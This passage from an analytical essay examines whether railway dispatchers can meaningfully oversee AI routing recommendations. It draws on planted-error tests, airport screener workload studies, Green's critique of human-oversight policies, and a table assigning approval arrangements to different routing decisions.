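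Planted errors may also improve checking directly. Further experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items. This is one reason a railway's tests would need to cover several kinds of error.

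Chen and Howe (2016) had less success with planted targets in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared having two people check each image with having one person check it among many planted targets, keeping the workload the same. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the planted targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, with little sign that people had become better at telling targets from other shapes. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial observers in each, but they suggest that planted errors may mainly make people more willing to reject.

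In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI advice in general. The organisation chooses an error the person could have avoided by working alone, then assesses the risk of showing it to them. After the test, it checks for harm, explains the exercise to the person and offers training if necessary. The researchers warn that such drills can make staff anxious or too suspicious of good advice, and they have not yet tested the proposal in a workplace.

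Hunter and colleagues are most cautious about drills where time is short or decisions are irreversible, and they would allow only training exercises in settings such as nuclear command. The live tests suggested earlier for ordinary overtakings would avoid these dangers. A railway would probably suspend those tests during a major disruption, so it would need a simulator to measure the catch rate when dispatchers are under the most pressure.

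### Workload limits and rotation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of reviewing X-ray images at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Many screeners then move to another job at the checkpoint.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups found about 86 percent of the planted threats. In the longer sessions, performance declined over time only when screeners had many images to check per minute. They then worked faster and found fewer threats.

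The screeners with longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, which may have helped their results. An earlier simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, also found no decline over 60 minutes, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress.

A railway would therefore probably gain more from limiting how many recommendations reach one dispatcher than from enforcing a strict 20-minute rotation. The software could send any recommendations above the limit to a colleague or let them lapse. Rotation is still useful if dispatchers spend part of the shift planning by hand, which keeps their skills up. But after a handover in the middle of a disruption, the new dispatcher would first have to find out why a train is waiting.

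Buser and colleagues also found that differences between screeners explained much more of the variation in performance than time and workload did. An average for the whole control room could hide one dispatcher who catches almost everything and another who catches very little.

### How an operator can measure its own catch rate

As the Frankfurt figures showed, an acceptance rate is not enough. The operator has to review samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

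Suppose dispatchers accept 9,400 recommendations in a month and reject 600, not counting those that lapse. Experienced colleagues review a random 200 of the rejected recommendations and find 30 wrong ones, which suggests 90 in all. They also review 470 of the accepted recommendations and find two wrong ones, which suggests 40 in all. The estimated catch rate is 90 out of 130, or 69 percent, and the false rejection rate is about 5 percent.

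The false rejection rate is fairly reliable, but the catch rate is not, because it depends on those two errors. Sampling chance alone could put it anywhere from about 38 to 95 percent. Planted errors solve this problem because the operator knows exactly how many there were, and the sample of real decisions shows which kinds of error are worth planting.

The reviewers should see what the dispatcher could have known at the time, including telephone calls, but not whether the dispatcher accepted the recommendation or how the trains ran afterwards. When reviewers disagree about a case, the railway should report it separately instead of assigning it to either group.

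Recording a first judgement can also show whether the AI's advice changed the decision. Experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) ask people for a decision, show them the AI's advice and then ask again. If a dispatcher first chooses 1234 and switches to 567 after seeing the software recommend it, the software has probably influenced the decision. If the dispatcher chose 567 from the start, nobody can tell whether they would have relied on the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains.

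When operators change the screen, they need to measure both how often people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found in an experiment on tutoring decisions that written reasons made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A railway that measured only rejections of correct advice would have judged the written reasons an improvement.

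### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Few organisations measure any of this before they promise that a person will check their AI. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such promises can do harm. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

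Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. The evidence he reviews is consistent with the experiments described earlier. He also objects that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm as more accurate than people, then answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

One of Green's examples is *Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court approved the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify the change if it does. Letting the judge use discretion doesn't show that the score changes sentences or that it is good enough to do so.

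Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than those who operated it.

One proposal would require an agency to justify its choice in writing before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would have to show how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much human discretion the decision needs. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works, starting with laboratory tests on ordinary people and then on professionals, and keep monitoring the results once the algorithm is in use. The public or an elected body would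 have to approve the justification before the agency could start.

Green wrote about decisions on individuals, such as bail and welfare, where rights and discretion matter more than they do when one train overtakes another. A public vote on each version of ADA-PMB would be excessive, but the optimiser's priorities affect competing companies and their passengers, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a published justification of them. Green's demand for evidence is the easiest to apply to railways. A railway should show that dispatchers catch a useful share of errors before it counts their sign-off as a safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier more mildly propose that technical standards under the EU AI Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias.

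### The case for keeping a person who can refuse

Green accepts some of the reasons for keeping people involved and does not want algorithms to decide alone. Human discretion lets officials respond to situations that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. He also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of its errors.

The harder problem for his proposal is that some of a person's value may be impossible to prove in advance. A test can measure how often dispatchers catch ignored closures because somebody thought to plant them, but not how dispatchers would respond to a failure that nobody has imagined. Petrov faced such a failure in 1983, when sunlight on clouds set off a false missile warning, and no reasonable number of trials could have measured beforehand how often people would catch it.

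People could use that argument to justify any useless check, so it needs limits. It is strongest when refusing is safe and causes little disruption, and when the person has information that the software lacks. A signaller who has just spoken to a maintenance team meets both conditions, unlike a second dispatcher looking at the same screen.

People can also have the power to refuse decisions without having to sign every one. British signallers can block a route or take over from automatic route setting, but they don't have to approve the thousands of routes it sets correctly. The railway still has to pay for them to be there, but this arrangement takes up their time only when they act. Regular practice and a few sign-offs on difficult cases would help them keep the skills they need to refuse.

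### Which routing decisions need which approval?

The table applies these arguments to train routing. It assumes that the interlocking is working, except in the last row.

| Decision | What the value formula supports | What Green's argument supports | What the case for refusal supports | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine timetabled route | No sign-off, because errors are rare and cheap | Automation, if tests show that it is reliable | A signaller who can step in | Automatic setting within fixed limits |
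| Ordinary overtaking | Sign-off only if review is quick | Sign-off only if tests show a benefit | A signaller who can refuse | Advance approval of a range, with a veto |
| Unusual train, or a route near a recent closure | Sign-off, because errors are more likely | Sign-off, if staff catch these errors in tests | Sign-off by someone with local information | Signaller's sign-off, after an independent data check |
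| Plan for the next hour of a major disruption | Sign-off, because one review covers many trains | Mainly human judgement, because goals conflict | A dispatcher who can change or withdraw the plan | Dispatcher's sign-off, with an expiry time |
| Priorities between train companies | One review of the policy | Published justification and outside approval | A regulator who can refuse | Advance approval and sampled review |
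| Reopening a track after maintenance | Sign-off, because an error could kill someone | Proof that the procedure works | A maintenance team that can keep the track closed | The team's confirmation, then the signaller's sign-off |
| Overriding a protection | Review, even if errors are very rare | No reliance on a person's check alone | Two people who can each refuse | Dual approval, a technical check and a slow first train |

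In the earlier example, approving an ordinary overtaking had a benefit of only about three seconds per recommendation, even when the approval was always on time, so small changes in the share of errors dispatchers catch or in the queue can reverse the result. DB currently has a person accept every overtaking, which is reasonable while nobody has published how often the software is wrong or how many of its errors dispatchers catch. Once DB has measured both, it could start approving ranges in advance on lines where the results are good.

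The balance is very different for overriding a protection. Suppose a collision would do €50 million of harm, a second person would prevent 70 percent of wrong overrides, and the check would cost €500 in delay. Ignoring false rejections, which would only delay a train further, the check pays for itself if more than one override in 70,000 would lead to a collision. The second person should have to find out where every nearby train is and which routes are already set, without hearing the first person's conclusion. AI software could help gather that information but should have no means of issuing the override.

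Reopening a track needs confirmation from the people who were working on it, because only they know whether everyone has left. An AI system could remind the signaller that the work was due to finish by 14:30, but it should not reopen the track then just because nobody has objected.
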